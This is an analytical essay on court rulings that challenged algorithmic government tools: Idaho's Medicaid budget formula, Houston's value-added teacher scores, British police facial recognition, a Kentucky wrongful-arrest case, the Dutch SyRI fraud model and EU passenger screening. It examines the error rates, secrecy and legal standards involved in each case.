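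The plaintiffs sued in January 2012, after the department cut their budgets. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the cuts were as large as 40%, according to the lawsuit, and that the department at first refused to explain them because it considered the formula a trade secret. Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts. The department then had to let the plaintiffs copy the documents it had used to calculate their budgets, and its staff had to answer questions under oath.

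### From 3,512 records to 733

The department had built the formula from records of what participants needed and what their care had cost. Most of those records turned out to be unusable.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Left after the department discarded plainly erroneous records | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used by the software | 733 |

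In 643 records, the Medicaid number didn't match any in the department's systems. Others had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The software rejected the last 265 because they lacked crucial answers from the needs assessment, a problem the department discovered only later. Winmill put the loss at 66%, which fits if the count starts from the 2,200 records, but the loss was 79% of all 3,512.

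The department replied that the final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. That may be true, but statistical significance only accounts for chance. A random sample of 733 people would give a good estimate of average costs, but if records were missing for a systematic reason, the estimate could be wrong at any sample size. The department's own analyst had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in its record-keeping. Winmill reasoned more simply that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

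The most damaging figures came from the department's own staff. One official estimated that the tool set an inadequate budget for up to 10% of participants, and another put it at about 15%, which meant between 360 and 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the program. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but hundreds of others could still have had too little. In earlier years, employees had raised 62% of the tool's budgets that they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to seek a review. The department had since abolished these reviews.

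The department also knew that it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never counted how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the department had intended to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop during the litigation over the tool's accuracy.

### How unreliability became a constitutional violation

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. A federal appeals court had already held that the participants had a property interest in their benefits. To decide what process the state owed them, Winmill applied the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, a judge weighs how much the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will cause a mistaken loss, the likely benefit of added safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would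 place on the government. A tool's error rate is direct evidence about the risk of a mistaken loss.

An error rate of 10% to 15% might have been tolerable if participants could easily get mistakes corrected, but they couldn't. On appeal, officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined. They gave no reasons when they refused. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without family or an advocate could appeal, the program manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

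Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property. He didn't set an acceptable error rate, and wrote only that he was not requiring perfection. He also didn't decide between the two sides' experts, who disagreed about how to fix the tool. He gave the department 90 days to file a plan, prepared with the plaintiffs' lawyers, for improving the tool and testing it regularly. The department also had to define "health and safety", find someone to help each participant with an appeal, and let participants use their assessment booklets as evidence.

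### Ten years without a replacement

The two sides then settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the department would replace the tool, within 24 months if possible, and ask the court to approve a plan for regular testing. Until the new model was running, participants would keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011, unless the old tool gave them more. Formally, this was continuing review, since the judge kept the power to enforce the agreement. But the department did not have to test the new model until after introducing it, so every delay in replacing the tool also delayed the testing.

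The department missed the target, and then missed the June 2022 deadline Winmill had set. He held it in contempt in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). When a condition on federal pandemic funding complicated the new tool's launch, the department had postponed it without asking him for more time. The plaintiffs' lawyers had also rejected its testing plan, which it never took to the court. Winmill accepted that the department had made serious efforts and called part of the question a close call. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. By then he had appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out a court order. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform whole state agencies.

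As of January 2026, the department was still looking for a new model and had gone "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The frozen budgets have protected the original plaintiffs from most of the harm caused by the delay. But new participants have no earlier budget to keep, so they start with a figure from the tool that Winmill found unconstitutional in 2016.

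### What a teacher's score measured

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher improved pupils' test results. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores with its product EVAAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands, and a result between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average.

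Suppose a teacher's pupils fall 3 points short of expected growth. If the standard error is 2, the teacher scores −1.5, in the second-lowest band. If the standard error is 1.2, perhaps because the teacher has more pupils, the same shortfall gives a score of −2.5, in the lowest band. Even if the model is sound, about 2 in 100 average teachers would score below −2 in a given year by chance.

In 2012 the Houston district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left annually. The district argued that a hearing officer could treat the score as only one factor, much as the Wisconsin court had said of COMPAS in *Loomis*. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score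 the school board used to define an ineffective teacher.

### A score nobody could recompute

SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. A teacher would also have needed other people's data, because each score depended on comparisons with other pupils. The district told teachers that correcting a single score would require paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

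Smith defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had followed its own method with the right data and working software. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation software would have been an error under this definition. His main precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the urine samples had been destroyed. The appeals court held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves, and that cross-examining the laboratory's director was no substitute. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is an established technique, while experts still disputed value-added scoring.

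The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Smith denied this on the procedural claim because the evidence showed that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He granted it on the claim that the scores were irrational. As with Ewert's Charter claim, the teachers had to show that there was no rational connection to the goal, and one of their own experts had agreed that there was fairly good evidence of a correlation with pupils' test-score growth. Smith concluded that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He cited a Tennessee ruling in which the judge reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be good enough, because civil trials require only 51% certainty. This comparison is mistaken because a confidence level describes how often a method's margins of error would contain the true value, not how likely it is that a particular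 teacher's rating is right.

The trial never took place, and no court decided whether the scores were accurate. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said*, American School & University, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the agreement ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

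Winmill could judge the Idaho tool's accuracy because the department had disclosed its data and its staff had testified about the errors. The Houston teachers did not have to prove any errors, because the secrecy itself was the legal fault. Smith, like the judges in *Ewert*, therefore did not have to resolve the experts' dispute. This makes a claim like the Houston teachers' much less expensive to bring than one like the Idaho plaintiffs', whose lawyers were due about $400,000 in fees by March 2016, partly for investigating the tool. But the Houston ruling does less to ensure that a score is any good. A district that published a crude formula and all its data would satisfy Smith's test, and it could probably keep using the formula under the rationality standard.

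Other courts have treated secrecy as a fault. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 under a contractor's secret algorithm. A federal court found an unacceptable risk of error because nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used. In the Dutch *SyRI* case, the state likewise withheld the model used to detect welfare fraud.

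### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure lets competitors copy their work and lets people learn which answers produce the best result. The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet made both arguments. Winmill weighed them against the risk of error, which was substantial because assessors copied scores by hand between pages and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He thought that a protective order, which limits who may see a document and how they may use it, would prevent most of the harm from disclosure, especially if participants saw only the scoring pages they needed. In Houston, Smith reasoned that the district had no right to fire teachers on the basis of SAS's secrets, even though the teachers had no right to those secrets. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

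That remedy works if an agency can manage without the tool, as Houston's schools could. Idaho still needed a way to set budgets, and a dispute over secrecy ruined its first attempt at a replacement. The department had chosen the SIS-A, an assessment owned by a professional association that refused to let participants see the user's manual under any circumstances. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted access only for people whose budgets had been cut, after the assessment and on request. That limit would stop people from rehearsing for that assessment, though not for the next year's. The association also sold the manual on its website without requiring buyers to prove their qualifications, which made its secrecy doubtful.

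In a 2023 ruling in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused to let the department withhold the manual, because without it the assessment was a "black box". She suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could instead check a participant's results and testify about them. A similar arrangement could suit an AI safeguard, because its details would help an attacker far more than a manual helps someone claiming benefits. In Idaho, however, the association had already given notice that it would not renew its contract, and after Winmill upheld Dale's ruling in 2024 the department had to choose another tool. The court could forbid the state to use a secret assessment but could not make the owner keep supplying one. The association had many other customers, since the SIS-A was in use in 20 states and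 the District of Columbia, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs. Winmill later found that nobody appeared to have foreseen the problem when a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers evaluated the tool.

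## Police facial recognition: Bridges, Thompson and Osorio

Unlike the Idaho plaintiffs and the Houston teachers, who knew that an agency had scored them, people who walk past a police facial recognition camera often do not know that it has scanned them. The system deletes almost all of their data within moments, which makes its errors hard to study afterward, both for the police and for anyone who sues them. English courts ruled on these cameras in 2020 and 2026. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered what a single match allows a detective to do.

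### From a face in the street to a police stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photos of people the police want to find:

1. Officers load the photos, many of them taken in custody, into the system as a watchlist.
2. The software measures the facial features in each photo and stores them as a set of numbers, or biometric template.
3. A camera films the street, and the software makes a template of each face it detects.
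4. The software compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. If a score passes a preset threshold, the software alerts an officer. If none does, it deletes the passer-by's template at once.
6. The officer compares the two pictures and decides whether anyone should approach the person.

The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts and more misses. A longer watchlist means more false alerts, because every added photo is another chance of a false match. If the chance of a false match with one photo is *q*, the chance of at least one false match on a list of *N* photos is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, or about *Nq* when *Nq* is small. So a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd.

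### Half a million faces in South Wales

According to the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said he had been near the cameras twice. The police couldn't check whether the system had scanned him, so they accepted his word.

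| | Shopping street, December 21, 2017 | Defense exhibition, March 27, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the watchlists | 919 | 514 |
| Correct alerts | 8 | 1 |
| False alerts | 2 | 0 |
| Arrests | 2 | 0 |

These two days were better than average. Police constable Dominic Edgell reviewed the deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018 and counted 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Only 28% of the alerts were correct, close to the 31% for the imaginary camera described earlier.

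The force's own operating procedure set a performance condition that the rate of false alerts should not exceed 1 in 1,000. If that meant 1 in 1,000 faces, half a million scans could produce 500 false alerts without exceeding the limit. The force's lawyer cited the passage with this limit to show that written rules governed who could go on a watchlist. The judges replied that the passage did not answer that question, and they had no reason to ask whether the force had kept to the limit.

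A lower court dismissed Bridges's claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three grounds. The first concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". This requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In South Wales, officers could put people on a watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence about them, and no rule limited where officers could use the cameras. Second, the force's data protection impact assessment, which is supposed to identify risks to the people whose data an organization uses, was defective. It assumed that the force was complying with Article 8 and so did not address the risks created by that wide discretion. Third, the force had failed to check for bias.

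Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges called the effect on him negligible and held that the scanning of many other people did not give it more weight. They wrote that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning is weak for a system whose errors matter mainly because police apply it to so many people. But the judges had already decided the case on other grounds, and they accepted that a court might count everyone affected if a claimant challenged a general policy instead of the system's use on two particular days. On appeal, Bridges's lawyer did not argue that the police could have used a less intrusive method, so the court did not examine that part of the necessity condition.

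### A duty to check for bias

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty grew out of the official inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Bridges claimed that the force had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, without alleging that it was.

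Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, testified for Bridges that accuracy depends heavily on the faces a developer uses to train the software. If some groups are underrepresented, the software may make more errors about them. Jain could not say whether this had happened to NeoFace Watch, the product used in South Wales, because he had no access to its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, replied that the data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances could not establish that the software was unbiased.

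The police relied on Edgell's review. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, compared with 84 of 102 (82%) for women. White people accounted for about 98% of both the correct and the false alerts. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias, but his figures could not support any conclusion about false positive rates because he did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. The table applies his counts to two invented crowds of 100,000 people.

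| Share of women in the crowd | False alerts per 10,000 men | False alerts per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 17 |
| 25% | 17 | 34 |

The same alerts could mean that the software was worse for men or twice as bad for women, depending on the mix of men and women in the crowd. His figures on ethnicity were also weak because only about three of the false alerts involved people who weren't white. Many of the women's false alerts came from two watchlist photos of people with unusually generic features, so a different watchlist could have changed the result.

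The police said they could not record the makeup of the crowd because the system deleted the data to protect privacy. This safeguard conflicts with monitoring the system's performance. The judges accepted the police's explanation but said the software might still be biased and somebody needed to test it. The volunteers who help the police measure how often the software misses a match could also help test for bias, without anyone keeping strangers' data.

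The lower court had been impressed by the lack of evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought this put "the cart before the horse", since the purpose of the duty is to make an authority look for such evidence. An authority must take reasonable steps to get information it lacks, and it cannot delegate the duty to a supplier. The judges found the supplier's secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. An officer's review of every alert did not excuse them either, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

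As in *Ewert*, the claimant won without proving that the tool was inaccurate. But the judges did not specify a test, a deadline or an acceptable difference between groups. The equality duty governs how an authority decides, so an authority that investigates bias rigorously can satisfy it and still decide that other considerations matter more. A separate ban on discrimination would then be the main legal limit. The court granted only a declaration, in wording the police had proposed. A court in Buenos Aires, by contrast, suspended the city's facial recognition cameras until officials met certain conditions.

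The duty continues after the software goes into use. Roberts testified that his company typically released a new version of the algorithm every year. A force that tested one version would have good reason to test the next, although the judges did not say so explicitly.

### London's three permitted uses

The second English case began in February 2024, when Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge. The software wrongly matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The police then rewrote their policy and paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants challenged the new policy instead. The court therefore never ruled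 on the policy in force when officers stopped him.

The policy, dated September 11, 2024, permits live facial recognition for three purposes:

- to find people in crime hotspots, or in places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence indicates a likely threat to safety
- to find a person whom specific intelligence places at a particular location

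A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 meters across where the crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To apply this test, the police divide London into hexagons 400 meters from corner to corner and score each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which they occurred. They also count scores from neighboring hexagons, so that a small shift in the grid makes little difference. Officers may also rely on intelligence and "operational experience", and they may place cameras on access routes within about 300 meters of a hotspot.

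In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim on April 21. The two High Court judges wrote that the merits of facial recognition were not their concern. The case was a judicial review, the English procedure for testing whether a public body has acted lawfully, and Parliament and the common law had left policy choices about policing to the police. The judges could consider only the legal arguments the claimants had made. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology and argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use it. They did not argue that its use was disproportionate or that the police had breached the equality duty, so the system's accuracy and the need for it were not in dispute.

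On the question they had to decide, the judges found that the policy's limits worked together. Officers need a permitted purpose and location. Some people can go on a hotspot watchlist only if the police link them to the kinds of crime common in that area. Others, such as people wanted by the courts, need no connection to the area, but every deployment must still be proportionate. The judges read "operational experience" as the force's collective knowledge, not an individual officer's hunch. They also noted that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not named a specific safeguard that the policy lacked.

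The proportionality requirement includes necessity, so a senior officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. During the deployment, a commander must ensure that it remains necessary and may stop it at any time. On paper, this is a condition-based authorization in which the police check their own conditions. EU law instead generally requires a court or an independent authority to approve this kind of live identification. The judges saw only a blank copy of the form officers use to justify a deployment, which was enough to judge the policy's wording but not to show whether officers ever looked seriously for an alternative.

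### Accuracy figures that nobody contested

The judgment still contains more data on performance than *Bridges*. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's system on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, it measured a false positive rate of 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people, the tenfold increase that the formula predicts. A senior police official, Lindsey Chiswick, told the court that the test had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The claimants did not dispute this, and nobody referred the judges to the text of the report, so they could not tell how large a difference the test could have detected. With errors this rare, detecting a difference would require many thousands of faces from each group.

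The police also reported results from the street. From January to early September 2024, they recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. They raised the threshold to 0.62 and then 0.64 that July. From September 11 to the end of the year, none of the 453 alerts was false. At the earlier 2.1% rate, about ten would have been false, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. From January to October 10, 2025, the police counted 12 false alerts.

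These figures are much better than those from South Wales, but a court testing accuracy would have had further questions. The false alert rate in early 2024 was less than a fifth of the laboratory's, even though the police used watchlists of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names and mostly the same threshold. One possible reason is that people in the street turn away or cover their faces, which would also make the system miss more of the people it is looking for. The judgment does not give a miss rate for street use, and the higher threshold would probably increase misses.

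The figures are also relevant to necessity. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, analyzed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which the police scanned about 1.7 million faces. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and the police positively identified an average of 0.06% of the list. An average deployment thus involved about 13,000 scans and nine identifications. The claimants did not ask the court to decide questions such as whether the police could have found those nine people in a less intrusive way.

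### Why the judges refused the expert reports

The claimants wanted to rely on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who had calculated how much of London the hotspot rule covered. He estimated that 47% of the area lay in potential hotspots and another 38% near access routes, or 85% in total. Chiswick objected that he had included private gardens and the Thames. According to the police, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where a camera could stand covered 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads and paths and arrived at 62%.

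The estimates differ partly because the police figure of 7.6% is a share of all London, including places where nobody could put a camera, while Utley's 62% leaves most of those places out. The policy's wording also matters, because an area can qualify by being in the top quarter for either its crime rate or the rise in that rate, and the two quarters could together cover up to half of London.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the reports, without deciding who was right, and called Utley's totals "unenlightening". They reasoned that a policy covering most of London could be lawful and one covering a small area could be arbitrary. The claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter, which largely determined the result. They also argued that police could pick almost any crowded place, but had not asked Utley to study crowds. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) gives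 the broader reason that the reports concerned the technology's reach or effectiveness rather than the policy's lawfulness. In judicial review, a court admits expert evidence only if it reasonably needs that evidence to resolve a legal question.

That rule is less of an obstacle to technical evidence than it may seem. Jain's evidence mattered in *Bridges* because the equality duty made the force's knowledge of possible bias a legal issue. If Thompson and Carlo had relied on the same duty, evidence about the laboratory test might have been relevant, including whether the test was still adequate after the police changed the threshold. A challenge to the policy's proportionality could also have made the number of people it affected relevant, and *Bridges* had left open the possibility of counting everyone a general policy affects.

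### What the ruling left open

William Page, a legal academic at the University of Birmingham, argues on the law blog Inforrm that the court only partly examined the legality of the police's practice. It did not decide whether using the cameras was necessary or whether the police were reusing watchlists, though two lists of exactly the same size suggested that they were. The judges described the claim of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", and Page calls the failure to develop it a missed opportunity. His criticism is a fair warning against treating the ruling as general approval of facial recognition, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of the judges, who could not decide claims that the claimants had not brought.

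In May 2026 Thompson intended to appeal. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had closed a consultation on new rules for police biometrics in February. Police use was still expanding in November, when Merseyside Police was preparing to use live facial recognition in Liverpool and the Metropolitan Police had started a trial of phone-based facial recognition with 100 officers, according to *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), from the news digest Crow's Nest. The policy the High Court upheld covers a dedicated camera system, so the ruling does not settle whether the rules for phones are adequate. The laboratory's 2023 results would not automatically apply to phones either.

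### One match in Kentucky

Under London's policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal judge in Kentucky treated a similar limit as a constitutional requirement. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which matched it to an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now newsletter, 2026) reports that the software also matched the image to another man's Facebook profile. If so, at least one match was wrong. Police arrested Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

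Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from liability unless they violated clearly established law.

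The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, an early stage at which the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

Meredith did not need to know the software's error rate to judge how much weight to give a single match. Even very accurate software can point to an innocent person when it searches a large database. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search of 10 million photos will turn up about ten lookalikes. Requiring corroboration makes such errors less harmful without anyone having to measure them, but only if the additional evidence is independent. A witness may also mistake a lookalike for the culprit, so evidence of where the suspect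 was is more useful than another identification based on his face.

The rule also lets a police department keep using poor software, provided that its detectives investigate further before they arrest anyone. A lawsuit over a single arrest gives a judge little reason to examine the system. But Robert Dillon, whom an algorithm wrongly linked to an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, seeks a permanent injunction in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026). This could give a court continuing power over how the police use facial recognition matches.

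## European data-protection rulings: SyRI, passenger screening and renewed threats

Thompson and Carlo did not ask the High Court whether London's cameras were necessary or proportionate. Other European courts have had to answer those questions about systems that search everyone's data for a few suspects. The main cases concern a Dutch model for finding welfare fraud, the screening of air passengers, and French rules on keeping phone and internet records.

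### What a state has to justify

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must be lawful and "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar test and a separate right to data protection. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. Judges usually ask first whether the measure has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as preventing terrorism. They then ask whether it can help achieve that aim, and whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. Finally, they ask whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

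A claimant only has to show that the state has interfered with the right, which is easy. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the passenger case, the EU's highest court repeated that giving personal data to a public authority is an interference even if the data are not sensitive and nobody is inconvenienced (CJEU, 2022). The state then has to justify the interference. That makes the system's performance relevant, because if it finds nobody, it intrudes on everyone for no benefit, however serious the danger it was meant to address. The Houston teachers, by contrast, had to show that their scores had no rational connection to the district's goal.

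European judges have demanded less proof of performance than this reasoning suggests, but they have been much stricter about safeguards and about whether anyone outside the agency can check the system.

### A fraud model the state kept secret

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to find people who might be committing welfare, tax or employment fraud. The law allowed it to combine 17 categories of data, covering matters such as work, debts, housing and education. The judges in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that did not qualify. The system worked as follows:

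1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. A processing agency combined their files and replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software compared the files with a list of risk indicators and awarded points for each one that applied. The less likely an indicator was to occur, the more points it earned.
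4. If the total reached a preset cut-off, the agency restored the person's identity and sent the data to the ministry's inspectorate.
5. Analysts there decided whether the person was worth investigating. If so, the minister sent a risk report to the public bodies, which could use it for up to 20 months.

The state did not disclose the model, its indicators or the data used in particular projects, arguing that people would change their behavior to avoid detection if it did. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and that the inspectorate had validated it, but gave the judges no evidence to check either claim. The judges worked on the assumption that the government was not using deep learning, although the law allowed it.

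The few published examples show why validation mattered. One was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered multiple vehicles within a short time. Few people do this, so the indicator might carry many points, but rarity alone is not evidence of fraud. The government would have needed to show that such people committed fraud more often than others.

The court held that the legislation had to contain enough safeguards to ensure that the intrusion was always proportionate. It ruled against the state because it could not conclude that this was so without insight into the model or some other protection to make up for the secrecy. It did not find that the model was inaccurate. The analysts' review was not a sufficient safeguard, because nobody outside knew how they made their selection. The judges were also concerned that SyRI might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background,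 especially as the government had used it only in neighborhoods it regarded as problem areas.

Each public body assessed whether its own data were needed, but no independent body assessed whether the combined files were necessary before the minister approved a project. The steering group that advised him was made up of organizations with their own interest in fighting fraud.

However, the claimants lost on effectiveness. They argued that SyRI projects had produced no useful results. The Hague District Court answered that fraud was a serious problem, citing €153 million in social security fraud alone, and that the state did not have to establish effectiveness beforehand. This is sensible for a new system, since nobody can measure results before the first trial. But the government had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and had started five more since 2015, so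 the judges could have asked how many of the people flagged had committed fraud.

The law required the public bodies to feed back what happened after each risk report, and the minister had to use this feedback to evaluate the model. This was a form of continuing review, but it left the minister to check his own system. It would also have missed fraud by people below the cut-off, whom nobody had a reason to investigate.

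The court declared that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect. It refused to order disclosure of the models, partly because the claimants could seek it through a separate administrative procedure. As in Houston, the system lost its legal basis while its owner kept its workings secret. Because the ruling concerned the law rather than the accuracy of a particular version, a better model would not have met the court's objections, although a law that let outsiders check the model might have.

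### Screening every air passenger

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking information, known as passenger name records, to a national Passenger Information Unit. The records include itineraries, payment details and baggage. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with preset criteria meant to find suspects the police do not yet know. Examples in a European Commission (2020) review include routes longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. Staff then examine every match and decide whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

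The Commission published the share of passengers at each stage. The table converts its percentages into numbers per million passengers.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Discarded after human review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags discarded | 84% | 81% |

According to the judgment, at least five out of six flags proved incorrect in both years. The 2018 figure fits this, but the 2019 figure is slightly below five out of six. The share of flags that staff discarded hardly changed, but the number of passengers wrongly flagged per million more than doubled, which is more important. If permission to use the system had depended only on the share of correct flags, this increase would not have counted.

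The figures are weak evidence of whether the criteria work. They combine matches from the criteria with matches from databases, where a typical mistake is flagging a passenger who shares a name with a wanted person. A match passed human review if staff thought it deserved further attention, which doesn't mean the passenger had done anything wrong. There is also no figure for dangerous passengers whom the software missed.

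Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian constitutional court asked the CJEU whether the directive itself was valid. The CJEU called the screening "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance. It accepted that the many false positives limited the system's suitability, but found that they did not make it unsuitable, because screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. It added that the system's suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly.

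The evidence for those successes came from the governments that ran the screening. The Commission's review describes several, including a passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin whom the criteria picked out. Such cases show that the system can contribute to fighting crime, which was all the judges required, but not how much it contributes or whether it justifies collecting data on every passenger. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) called it regrettable that the directive survived. The judges answered the proposal to screen fewer people on flights to and from countries outside the EU by saying that excluding some travelers or regions would let suspects avoid detection. That is a good argument against exemptions, but it assumes that the criteria can find the suspects.

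### The conditions the judges added

The CJEU upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly, so that much of what the text appeared to allow is no longer lawful. Several of the limits resemble technical conditions:

- **No self-learning criteria.** The directive speaks of "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.
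- **Human review of every match.** Staff must follow clear, objective rules, and may not pass on a match that gives no reasonable suspicion or that seems to result from discrimination. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.
- **Regular re-examination.** The units must update the criteria as circumstances change and use their experience to reduce false positives as far as possible.
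- **Records and access.** The units must document their processing. A court that hears a passenger's challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

The first condition clearly covers software that rewrites its own criteria, but not necessarily a model that engineers train by machine learning and then leave unchanged. The judges' second reason was that opaque software can make it impossible to understand why it flagged someone, and so to challenge the result. That reason applies equally to an unchanging neural network. For simpler software, the condition means people must notice and correct drift themselves, which is why the duty of regular re-examination matters so much.

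The judges did not define how often "regularly" means, and they set no maximum rate of false positives. Catching errors therefore falls mostly to the human reviewers. If a unit's criteria get worse, its staff have to discard more matches, and an overworked team may start to approve doubtful ones. The proportion of matches approved would then rise, making the software appear to have improved. An inspector could test for this by having a second team review a sample of the same matches without seeing the first team's decisions.

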